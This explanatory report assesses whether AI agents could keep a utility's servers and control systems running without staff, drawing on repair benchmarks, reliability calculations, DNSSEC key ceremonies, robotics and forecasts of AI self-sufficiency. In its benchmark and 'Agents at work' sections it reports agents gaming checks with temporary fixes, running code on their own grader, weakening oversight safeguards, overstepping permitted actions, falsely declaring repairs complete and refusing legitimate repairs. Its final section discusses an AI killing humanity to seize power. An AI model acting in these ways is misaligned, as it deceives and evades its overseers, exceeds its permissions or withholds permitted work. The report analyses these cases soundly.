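Live tests let the agent change the running system. Most run on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across a group of computers and restarts or moves them as needed. *RIVA* (2026) describes an early one, Microsoft Research's AIOpsLab, which sets up a cloud application, introduces a fault and simulates users. Its tasks cover detecting, locating, explaining and repairing the fault. IBM's ITBench works similarly.

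High repair scores on these two tests mean little. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that the agent can see the program causing the fault and switch it off. In eight of ITBench's 18 repair tasks, a loop that restarts everything clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. A utility might want such a loop because it could restore the operators' view for a while without any AI, but it would also hide a fault that could return at a worse time.

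SREGym avoids these weaknesses. Its 90 problems include faults in hardware and operating systems. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for this work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The best repair rate was 78.5% and the best diagnosis rate was 72.6%, but no agent both diagnosed and repaired more than 60.7% of the problems. After a correct diagnosis, the repair succeeded in 68–89% of cases, depending on the agent and model. After a wrong one, it still succeeded in 22–62%, often because the agent found that the fault was still there and tried something else.

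The agents did much worse on the kinds of failure that earlier tests had left out. Claude Code explained and repaired about 61% of the older problems but 28% of the new ones. One new problem made a computer occasionally fail to read from its disk. In three attempts each, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application and never suggested checking the disk. This is a serious weakness at a site where nobody replaces ageing disks, though the models tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) are no longer the strongest.

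Small, unrelated disturbances also misled the agents, which tended to investigate the first anomaly they noticed. With these disturbances, Stratus's repair rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. A real control centre always has some minor alarms, so the results with disturbances are more realistic.

#### Repairs that don't last

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and stricter test. It set 20 tasks by introducing faults into an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service, and gave each agent an hour. After announcing that it had finished, the agent had to pass every check. Simulated users kept working for three minutes while a program measured errors and delays. The test also restarted the repaired service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had not touched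 anything outside its task.

Ten models passed about 35% of 3,000 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3% at one of its higher reasoning settings. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59% at a mean cost of $3.28, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% at $2.00. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

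Agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of attempts they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of these attempts passed. Half of the failures among these occurred because the service had not recovered, for example because a queue was still draining or duplicate records left by the fault remained. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept adjusting a system it had already fixed.

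The agents also judged their own work poorly. In 595 attempts at tasks with several faults, they made only some of the necessary changes, but they declared the repair complete in 549 of those attempts. Only 15 passed. FirstEnergy's computer staff made the same mistake in 2003. An unattended utility would need a check outside the agent's control to catch such errors.

Fu and colleagues cite three other results that matter here:

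- In R2Act, 39.5–62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair.
- When instructions for administration work were vague, coding agents overstepped their permitted actions in 55.8–67.8% of runs.
- In DBA-Bench, which tests database repair, human administrators repaired 93.4% of the faults safely and the best automated system 17.9%.

The last result is valuable because few of these tests give the same tasks to people. Without a human score, a pass rate of 64% could mean either that the agents are weak or that the tasks are very hard.

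### General command-line work

Terminal-Bench tests agents on a wider range of computer work, which they do by typing commands. Its newest versions include tasks involving music scores and mechanical drawings, so it measures administration only loosely, but it shows how fast agents are improving. When *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, with 89 tasks, the best agents scored below 65%. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64%, with an average task taking about six minutes and costing $0.50.

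Scores depend at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of model. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on the harder version 3.0. For version 4.0, the organisers removed eight tasks and fixed 19, and Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%. The rise from about 34% to 64.8% therefore comes partly from better models and partly from the changes to the tasks.

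| Test | What the agent must do | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Name every root cause from recorded data | 47% (average score) | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| SREGym | Explain the fault | 72.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SREGym | Repair the fault | 78.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SREGym | Both | 60.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Incident-Arena | Make a repair that lasts and has no side effects | 64.3% | GPT-6 Astra |
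| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete varied command-line tasks | 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

### Control-system software

AIOpsLab, ITBench, SREGym and Incident-Arena all use cloud or business applications, and none includes a SCADA server, an RTU or a PLC. OperAID, which Fu and colleagues mention, is a little closer to a control system because agents repair the core of a live 5G telephone network, but it has only three tasks. Judging by its title in the references of *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026), AssetOpsBench tests agents on operating and maintaining industrial equipment.

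Scores from cloud systems probably overstate what an agent could do with control software. Kubernetes keeps its settings in text files, produces detailed logs and can return a program to an earlier version with one command. Models are also trained on much public writing about it. In much SCADA software, staff change settings through windows and menus, and the manuals may be available only to customers. But control software changes rarely and has fewer parts than Incident-Arena's chat service, which runs 45 separate services. A utility could also write down its own procedures before the staff left, which would probably help more than a stronger model.

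### Writing security patches

An agent could also repair flaws in the software itself. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security agents, describes SAN2PATCH, which proposes several explanations of a flaw and discards those that fail a check. SAN2PATCH also uses the program's failures to revise its explanation. This approach works best when somebody can supply an input that reliably triggers the flaw.

A patch that passes its tests can still be wrong. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of all patches in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for software repair, count as correct but fail the developers' test suite. Users at a staffed company would soon report the remaining fault, but at an unattended utility, a bad patch to the SCADA server could leave the operators or the agent unable to see the state of the grid.

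The larger obstacle is the lack of access to the program's source code. Patching agents usually work on source code, and a utility normally has only the compiled program from its vendor. For an unattended control system, using the firewall to block access to a flaw is often better than patching it. The block is quick to apply, easy to reverse, and leaves the control software unchanged. It doesn't help if the RTUs need to reach the flawed service.

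### Agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks at the company without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate between 1 August and 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

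Of the two tasks, monitoring a training run is closer to an administrator's work, because the agent watches a long process for signs of trouble. Writing serving code is software development, so the 25% score is weak evidence of whether an agent could keep an existing server running. Even 79% is low for unattended use, since an agent that misses or mishandles one problem in five will on average deal with four before its first failure.

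For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that in an earlier set of OpenAI figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, which nobody could do at an unattended utility.

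Agents have also caused damage. Clark and colleagues cite a press report from March 2026 that Amazon tightened its controls on code after several outages, one of which AI had caused. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Agents in Incident-Arena sometimes tried to pass the checks without doing the repair, for example by replacing a lasting fix with a temporary one. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, one agent ran its own code on the computer that graded it. An agent that maintains a utility's servers therefore shouldn't have permission to change the program that monitors it.

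### What 99% success means over 200 tasks

A small error rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent succeeds at each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that n tasks all succeed is pⁿ. For 200 tasks at 99%:

0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134

The chance of at least one failure is therefore 87%. It reaches 50% after 69 tasks. To have a 90% chance of completing all 200 tasks, the agent would need a success rate of 99.95% per task, or about one failure in 1,900 tasks.

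Checks and retries can reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose a separate program tests the result of each task and detects a share d of the failures. The agent then restores the previous settings and tries once more. Some failures, a share u, are permanent as soon as they happen. If an attempt fails with probability q, the chance that the task ends in failure is:

q × [u + (1 − u)(1 − d + dq)]

The table uses q = 1%.

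| Safeguards | Tasks that end in failure | At least one failure in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 87% |
| Every failure detected and reversed, one retry | 0.01% | 2% |
| Same, but the check misses one failure in ten | 0.11% | 20% |
| Same as the second row, but one failure in ten is permanent | 0.11% | 20% |
| Check misses one in ten, and one in ten is permanent | 0.20% | 33% |

More retries would hardly improve the results in the last three rows, and better checks would help more, because almost all the remaining risk comes from failures that the agent didn't notice or couldn't reverse.

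The second row also depends on the retry being independent of the first attempt, but an agent that has misunderstood a product will often repeat its mistake. If half of all retries fail, 0.5% of tasks end in failure, and the chance of at least one failure in 200 tasks rises from 2% to 63%. Using a different model for the second attempt might help, as might giving the agent a record of what it tried before. An agent may also repeat a mistake across devices, for example by installing an unreadable certificate on all 50 gateways. Changing one device first and waiting a few days before changing the others limits the damage.

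#### Errors that nobody can reverse

An agent can undo many software changes if it first saves the old settings or copies the server's whole disk. Some network devices automatically return to the old setting unless the administrator confirms the new one within a few minutes. If an agent blocks its own connection by mistake, it can't confirm the change, so the device restores the old setting and the agent can reconnect.

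Other errors can't be fixed this way. An agent may delete the only copy of a control program, or interrupt a firmware installation and leave a device that can't start. It may replace a key and lose the old one, so that a distant RTU rejects every connection. Restoring a historian brings back the old records, but not the readings it missed while it was down. A mistaken command to open a breaker cuts off customers at once, and closing the breaker again doesn't undo the harm to a patient or a factory process. An agent that can do any of these things needs a limit it can't override, such as a copy it has no permission to delete.

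#### Whether the agent does more good than harm

An EMS has about 0.55 outages a year, based on NERC's figures. An AI agent repairs some outages but causes others through its own mistakes. Suppose it repairs 64.3% of all outages, its best rate in Incident-Arena, and carries out 200 routine tasks a year.

| Agent | Outages it causes per year | Half of systems have failed after |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | 15 months |
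| Makes no mistakes in routine tasks | 0 | 42 months |
| 0.11% of tasks cause an outage | 0.2 | 30 months |
| 1% of tasks cause an outage | 2 | 9 months |

The agent in the last row makes the system less durable than it would be with no agent. With these figures, an agent does more harm than good once it causes more than about one outage a year. This estimate is rough because it optimistically assumes that an agent could repair every kind of outage from a keyboard, and pessimistically assumes that every failed task in the last two rows stops the EMS. It also leaves out end dates. Even an error-prone agent is better than none if a certificate expires next month and no script can renew it.

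An agent can also cause trouble by repairing things that aren't broken. If it checks a system every hour and wrongly sees a fault in one check out of 1,000, it will start about nine unnecessary repairs a year, many more than there are real outages. SREGym and Incident-Arena always contain a fault, so they can't measure how often agents make this mistake. ORCA-bench, another test that Fu and colleagues describe, includes 195 cases with no fault, and the weakest model tested invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

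The safest design gives the agent as little routine work as possible. Scripts renew the certificates and clear the logs, and the agent acts only when a script fails or a simple test shows that a service has stopped. The agent's remaining tasks would be harder than average, so its success rate would fall, but it would have far fewer chances to break a working system.

### Conditions outside the tests

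The tests are very short compared with the months or years that administrators might be absent. SREGym allows half an hour per problem and Incident-Arena an hour. Even *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a long software test from Epoch AI, gives agents at most 20 hours per task. Each attempt also starts on a fresh system. An unattended agent would be working on a system altered by its own earlier repairs, including temporary fixes and changes it no longer has in memory. A utility could reduce this problem by having the agent log every change, but these tests don't show whether agents could make good use of such a log after a year.

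Old equipment is also difficult for agents. A substation may contain a converter box whose manufacturer has closed, with a manual that exists only on paper and a password that only one engineer knew. Agents learn by trying commands, which is reasonable on a test server but risky on a device that nobody can replace. A human administrator would phone a retired colleague or leave the box alone.

Safeguards within the models could also prevent repairs. Some models in Incident-Arena occasionally refused a repair because it looked like a cyberattack, though repeating the request usually solved this. A utility's agent would often do things that resemble an attack, such as resetting a password on a controller or getting around a failed login server, and might have no one to confirm that the work is legitimate.

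The tests also keep the agent connected. Fu and colleagues start timing only once the system is ready, and let the agent reach its model throughout the attempt. At a utility, the fault may be in the firewall, login server or internet line that the agent depends on. A model running on a computer inside the control centre wouldn't need the internet line. This seems feasible given that the small model scored 37% in ITBench-AA, though such a model would be less capable. It would still need power, cooling and a network path to the broken device. A second path, such as a mobile connection to the servers' remote-management hardware, protects against more of these faults, provided something tests it regularly and it doesn't rely on the same certificates.

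## Upkeep that needs access rights, spare parts or hands

An AI agent that can repair a server in a test may still be unable to do an administrator's job at a utility. Its login may not work, the network may have no path to the broken device, or the repair may need a new part and somebody to fit it. Staff could remove many of these obstacles before they leave, though this would often make the systems somewhat less secure.

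### Isolated networks and logins

In spring 2020, 37 employees of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's transmission grid, lived at work for eight weeks to avoid catching COVID-19. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how they moved into trailers at its two control centres on 23 March. Thirty-one were grid operators, and the rest were managers, caterers and facilities staff. One control centre ran the grid by day and the other by night.

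The operators couldn't work from home. *New Standards Seek to Illuminate Power Grid Cyber Risks*, from the security professionals' association ASIS, explains that much of the equipment that manages and distributes power isn't on a network that people can reach remotely. Utilities isolate it to make attacks harder. Operators are also hard to replace because they need months of training on software that shows tens of thousands of readings, updated every six seconds, according to Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. An AI agent might learn the software faster, but it couldn't have reached the isolated equipment from outside the building either.

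Utilities choose this isolation, and they have been giving some of it up. ASIS quotes Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying in 2020 that critical infrastructure was adding remote connections "at an alarming rate". A utility could also keep the isolation and install the agent on a computer inside the control centre. The agent still could not reach a substation device that has only a front panel or an unconnected service port, unless somebody first laid a cable.

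Logins are another obstacle. Many administrators log in with a hardware key, a small device or smart card that stores a cryptographic secret. The server sends a random number, the key signs it with the secret, and the server checks the signature. The secret never leaves the device, so an agent can't copy it, and many keys sign only when a person touches them. Before they go, staff could put a smart card in a reader on the agent's computer, or create an account for the agent and store its secret on that computer. Either way, an attacker who took over the computer could log in too.

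Some vendors keep the highest-level password for their equipment and use it only when they provide support. An agent without that password might be able to restart a device but not change its firmware. The utility could negotiate for a copy and test it while the vendor still provides support. A factory reset, which removed the attackers' password at the Polish heat plant, usually erases the settings as well and may require someone to press a button on the device.

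### Rules on human oversight

An agent may also lack permission to do a job it is able to do. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* is joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US National Security Agency announced its release on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

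The guidance advises utilities to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who can review or stop its actions. It recommends designs that send data out of the control network over those that give an AI system permanent access into it. It concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

These principles are advice, and they leave room for a good deal of maintenance, such as renewing certificates, that doesn't involve operating equipment like breakers. CISA and ASD's ACSC accept new remote connections if the utility approves them and routes them through its existing guarded entry point. They also suggest asking vendors whether their AI products can run on site without constant internet access, which would suit an agent inside the control centre.

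The harder conflict is that the guidance calls for systems to return to traditional automation or manual operation when the AI fails, and an unattended utility has nobody to operate anything manually. An agent that needs a person's approval would also wait forever. Staff could approve a list of actions in advance, such as renewing certificates, deleting old logs and restarting one server of a pair, while blocking all breaker commands. The agent could then do routine work with permission, but nobody could authorise a repair that wasn't on the list. Dropping the approval rule would be risky, given how often agents in tests wrongly declared a repair complete.

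| Barrier | What staff could do before leaving | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Install the agent inside it | Devices with no network connection |
| Hardware login key | Leave a card in a reader, or give the agent its own key | Greater damage if an attacker takes over the agent |
| Vendor's password | Obtain a copy and test it | Repairs that need the vendor's own files or software |
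| Human approval | Approve a list of actions | Faults that need an action not on the list |

### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

Some systems require people by design. The internet's name lookup system, DNS, starts from a set of root servers that direct computers to the servers for endings such as .com. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds signatures that let computers detect forged answers. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds the root's master key, which signs a second key held by Verisign, a US company. Verisign's key signs the root's other records. Computers that check DNSSEC signatures store a copy of ICANN's public key and use it to verify the other signatures.

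ICANN keeps the secret part of its key inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that it locks in safes at one site in California and another in Virginia. About four times a year, people meet at one of them for a key ceremony. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), written by a Verisign researcher, describes the steps:

1. Verisign sends ICANN a file with the keys that need signatures for the next quarter.
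2. At the ceremony, participants take a module, a laptop and several smart cards out of the safes. The laptop starts from a DVD, so nobody can have altered its operating system since the last ceremony.
3. Independent experts, called trusted community representatives, provide the smart cards that activate the module.
4. A Verisign employee proves their identity and reads out a list of words calculated from the file. The others check that the same words appear on the screen.
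5. The module signs the keys, and staff take the signatures away on a USB stick.

A routine ceremony lasts about three hours, according to *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling* by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root. In an emergency, ICANN could hold one with 48 hours' notice. It spreads the roles among people in different countries so that a small group can't secretly misuse the key. No AI agent, however capable, could perform the ceremony from a keyboard, and a redesign that allowed this would remove the protection the ceremony exists to provide.

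#### How long the signatures last

Each ceremony normally produces nine sets of signatures, which together cover one quarter. In CircleID's example, a new set becomes valid every 10 days and lasts 21 days. The last set for the fourth quarter of 2022 expired on 10 January 2023.

The root's signatures would last between two and five months, depending on when the people disappeared. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* gives 13 November 2025 as the date for signing the keys for the first quarter of 2026. If that quarter followed the same pattern, its last signatures expired around 12 April 2026, 150 days after the ceremony. If everybody had disappeared the day before the ceremony, the existing signatures would have run out on 10 January, 59 days later.

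In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic threatened to prevent a key signing ceremony. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, from a normal ceremony to asking operators around the world to switch off DNSSEC checks. ICANN warned that without a ceremony, name lookups would fail widely from July. On 23 April, seven people met in California while the trusted representatives took part remotely, as planned in ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. They prepared nine months of signatures instead of three. By the same calculation, these would have lasted almost a year from the ceremony. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* provided for another nine-month batch the following year.

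ICANN can therefore postpone the ceremony by months, but the 2020 arrangement still needed staff. ICANN planned to keep the signatures for the later quarters and release them to Verisign on the normal schedule, so if its staff had disappeared, the signatures for six of the nine months would have stayed in storage. Verisign's computers also have to keep signing the root's other records, and those signatures last only about two weeks. If Verisign's signing system failed and nobody repaired it, lookups would stop long before the ceremony's signatures ran out.

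When the signatures expire, computers that check DNSSEC reject every answer that depends on the root, even for domains that have no signatures of their own. A control network that uses fixed addresses or the utility's own internal names would mostly keep working. An agent that relies on an outside model could lose its connection, and public certificates could stop renewing. The agent could restore lookups on the utility's own name server by switching off the checks, usually with a single setting, but it couldn't switch them off for certificate authorities or anyone else.

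#### A broken safe and a discontinued part

The ceremonies also depend on ordinary hardware. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that a faulty mechanism in a safe delayed the February 2020 ceremony. The Register reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock.

The security modules also wear out, and IANA notes that ICANN has to buy new ones because their batteries can't be replaced on site. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the manufacturer was ending production of the existing model, so ICANN chose a different one and planned to introduce it with a new master key.

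ICANN began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the change went as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. Name servers that check signatures need the new key, and many collect it automatically if they are running while ICANN publishes both keys. A spare server with a disk image from before 2025 may have only the old key and reject every lookup.

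### When the agent needs what it is repairing

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows how a fault can block its own repair. During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to measure spare capacity on the network between the company's data centres, but it cut all the connections. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that the company had a program to catch such mistakes, but the program had a bug.

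Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about seven hours. Recovery was slower because staff were locked out of their offices and couldn't use the company's security login. Engineers also couldn't get into the data centres to fix the fault, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The servers still had power. An AI agent in a distant data centre would also have been cut off, but one with a direct cable to the local network equipment might have been able to undo the change that caused the outage.

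Staff can look for such loops before they leave. For each service, they list everything the agent needs to repair it, then everything those things need. If the service appears in its own list, the agent can't repair it by that route. For example, an agent might restart the directory server through a remote-access portal that checks the agent's login with the same directory. A local account that doesn't use the directory breaks the loop. A list can miss a connection nobody remembers, so it is also worth cutting the main network for a night, while staff are still there, to see whether the agent can get back in.

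Electricity creates the largest circular dependency, because the agent needs power from a grid that may need the agent to restart it. Suppose a computer in the control centre uses 500 watts and has its own 10 kWh battery, enough to run it for 20 hours. If it wakes for only five minutes in every hour, the battery lasts about ten days, ignoring the small amount it uses while asleep. However, the remote terminal units (RTUs) at substations depend on batteries that often last only about eight hours. By the second day, the agent would still be working but might have no RTUs to communicate with.

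### Parts, hands and robots

An agent with only software access can't replace a failed disk, worn battery or broken GPS clock, but staff can install spare disks and clocks in advance for the agent to switch to. This works less well for batteries, which age even when unused.

Once the installed spares run out, a person or a robot has to fit replacements. Data centres have long used robots for the narrow job of fetching tape cartridges inside purpose-built cabinets. Changing a disk in an ordinary server takes more steps, because the robot has to find the right rack and slot, release a catch, pull out the disk without disturbing the cables, and push in a new one. A utility could make this much easier by buying cabinets designed for a simple robot arm. Replacing a dead motherboard, or a converter box on a substation wall, would still require a more versatile robot.

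*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses whether humanoid robots could fill this gap. Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, says that factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, but that they aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their control software. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks their bodies aren't good enough yet either, especially their hands, sense of touch, battery life and durability. Robots are improving quickly, so both descriptions could soon be out of date.

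Durability matters because the robots need maintenance too. If a robot works for D days before it breaks, and another robot needs R days to repair it, robots spend about R/D of their working time repairing each other. If they break every seven days and take two days to repair, this is 29%. If repairs take longer than seven days, the robots can't keep up even if they do nothing else. A control centre may need only a few repairs a year, so its robot would mostly stand idle. The greater risk is that the robot's battery or joints fail in storage, which is a reason to keep at least two robots and test them regularly.

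Substations are a bigger problem than control centres because there are so many of them. A robot that can change a disk in one building cannot service an RTU 100 km away unless it can travel there, open the gate and bring the right part.

### Could AI survive without people?

A related dispute over what would happen to AI if everybody died grew out of the fear that a powerful AI might kill all humans to pursue its own goals. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that did this in a world like today's would probably doom itself.

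AI runs on an electricity grid that people operate, and the grid has many parts that break and that other people manufacture and replace. The chips that run AI models (GPUs) last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on specialised companies in different parts of the world. Much of what those companies' engineers know is unwritten, and they learn it from each other through experience.

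AI Impacts argues that an AI relying on its ability to work all this out alone would be gambling its future on skills it had never tested. The AI could test them first, but people would notice it making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would detect that it was lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force experts to help, but it would need all the relevant ones, in many countries. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. AI Impacts points out that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power.

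In a comment published with the article, a reader objects that it never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so misses obvious partial solutions, such as solar power. A small AI with a few chips, a solar panel and two working robots wouldn't need the grid. It could also salvage chips instead of making them. If it had 1,000 GPUs and ran ten at a time for six years each, the supply would last 600 years in theory, though electronic parts also age in storage. This is a strong reply to the claim that the AI would soon run out of power or chips, but its most doubtful assumption is that the robots could scavenge, rewire and repair each other.

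#### Two forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems that, together with the robots, factories and power plants supporting them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra accepts that AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy themselves, but thinks they might reach it within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The forecast depends on deployment as well as ability, because an AI that could run a power station with robots would still need enough robots in place when the people died.

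Lee's median forecast for self-sufficiency is 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. The main reason is that working prototypes have spread slowly. Six years after Lee saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus, their maker had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot with human-like abilities to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired ones.

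The number of robots needed makes a large difference. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double production every year. After n years they will have made:

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total passes one million in the seventh year, ten million in the tenth and 100 million in the fourteenth. If production kept doubling, the millions of robot bodies Cotra speaks of would fit a ten-year forecast, but Lee's 100 million wouldn't. The calculation also assumes that every robot keeps working. If each lasted only a year, about five million would be in service after ten years.

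Lee also doubts that AI would have the necessary knowledge. If everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI will learn unfamiliar jobs by reading and experimenting. The first answer is weaker for jobs that few companies have a reason to automate, such as maintaining one utility's 30-year-old substations.

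Yamakawa (2024) is more pessimistic, estimating in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that complete self-sufficiency could be more than a century away at 2024 levels of technology. The paper lists 21 technologies that an AI would need, including self-repair, spare parts and a sustainable energy supply. The estimate is weak evidence because it relies on language models' ratings of how difficult each technology is, and it doesn't reflect later progress.

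#### Software and physical work

| Claim | Made by | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People have to run power stations and replace parts | AI Impacts | Physical work |
| New GPUs need a worldwide supply chain | AI Impacts | Physical work |
| Experts' unwritten knowledge is hard to copy | AI Impacts, Lee | Software, but learning it needs practice on real machines |
| People would notice an AI practising these skills | AI Impacts | Human oversight |
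| Poor control software holds robots back more than poor bodies | Cotra | Software |
| Hands, batteries and repair costs hold robots back | Lee | Physical work |
| Some part of many jobs will still need a person on site | Lee | Physical work |

Fast progress in language models supports Cotra's side on the software claims. It is much weaker evidence on the other claims, except that better AI may help engineers design better robots. Cotra also mentions an alternative to humanoids: a very capable AI could invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks developing it could take decades.

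Keeping a utility's servers running is a much smaller task than self-sufficiency because it doesn't require making new chips. It is closer to a weaker milestone that Cotra and Lee also discuss, in which AI makes the decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those workers, but that supporting a whole society this way would take tens of millions of them. Cotra guesses that today's AI also depends on tens of millions of people, and would like somebody to count them and track how the number changes.
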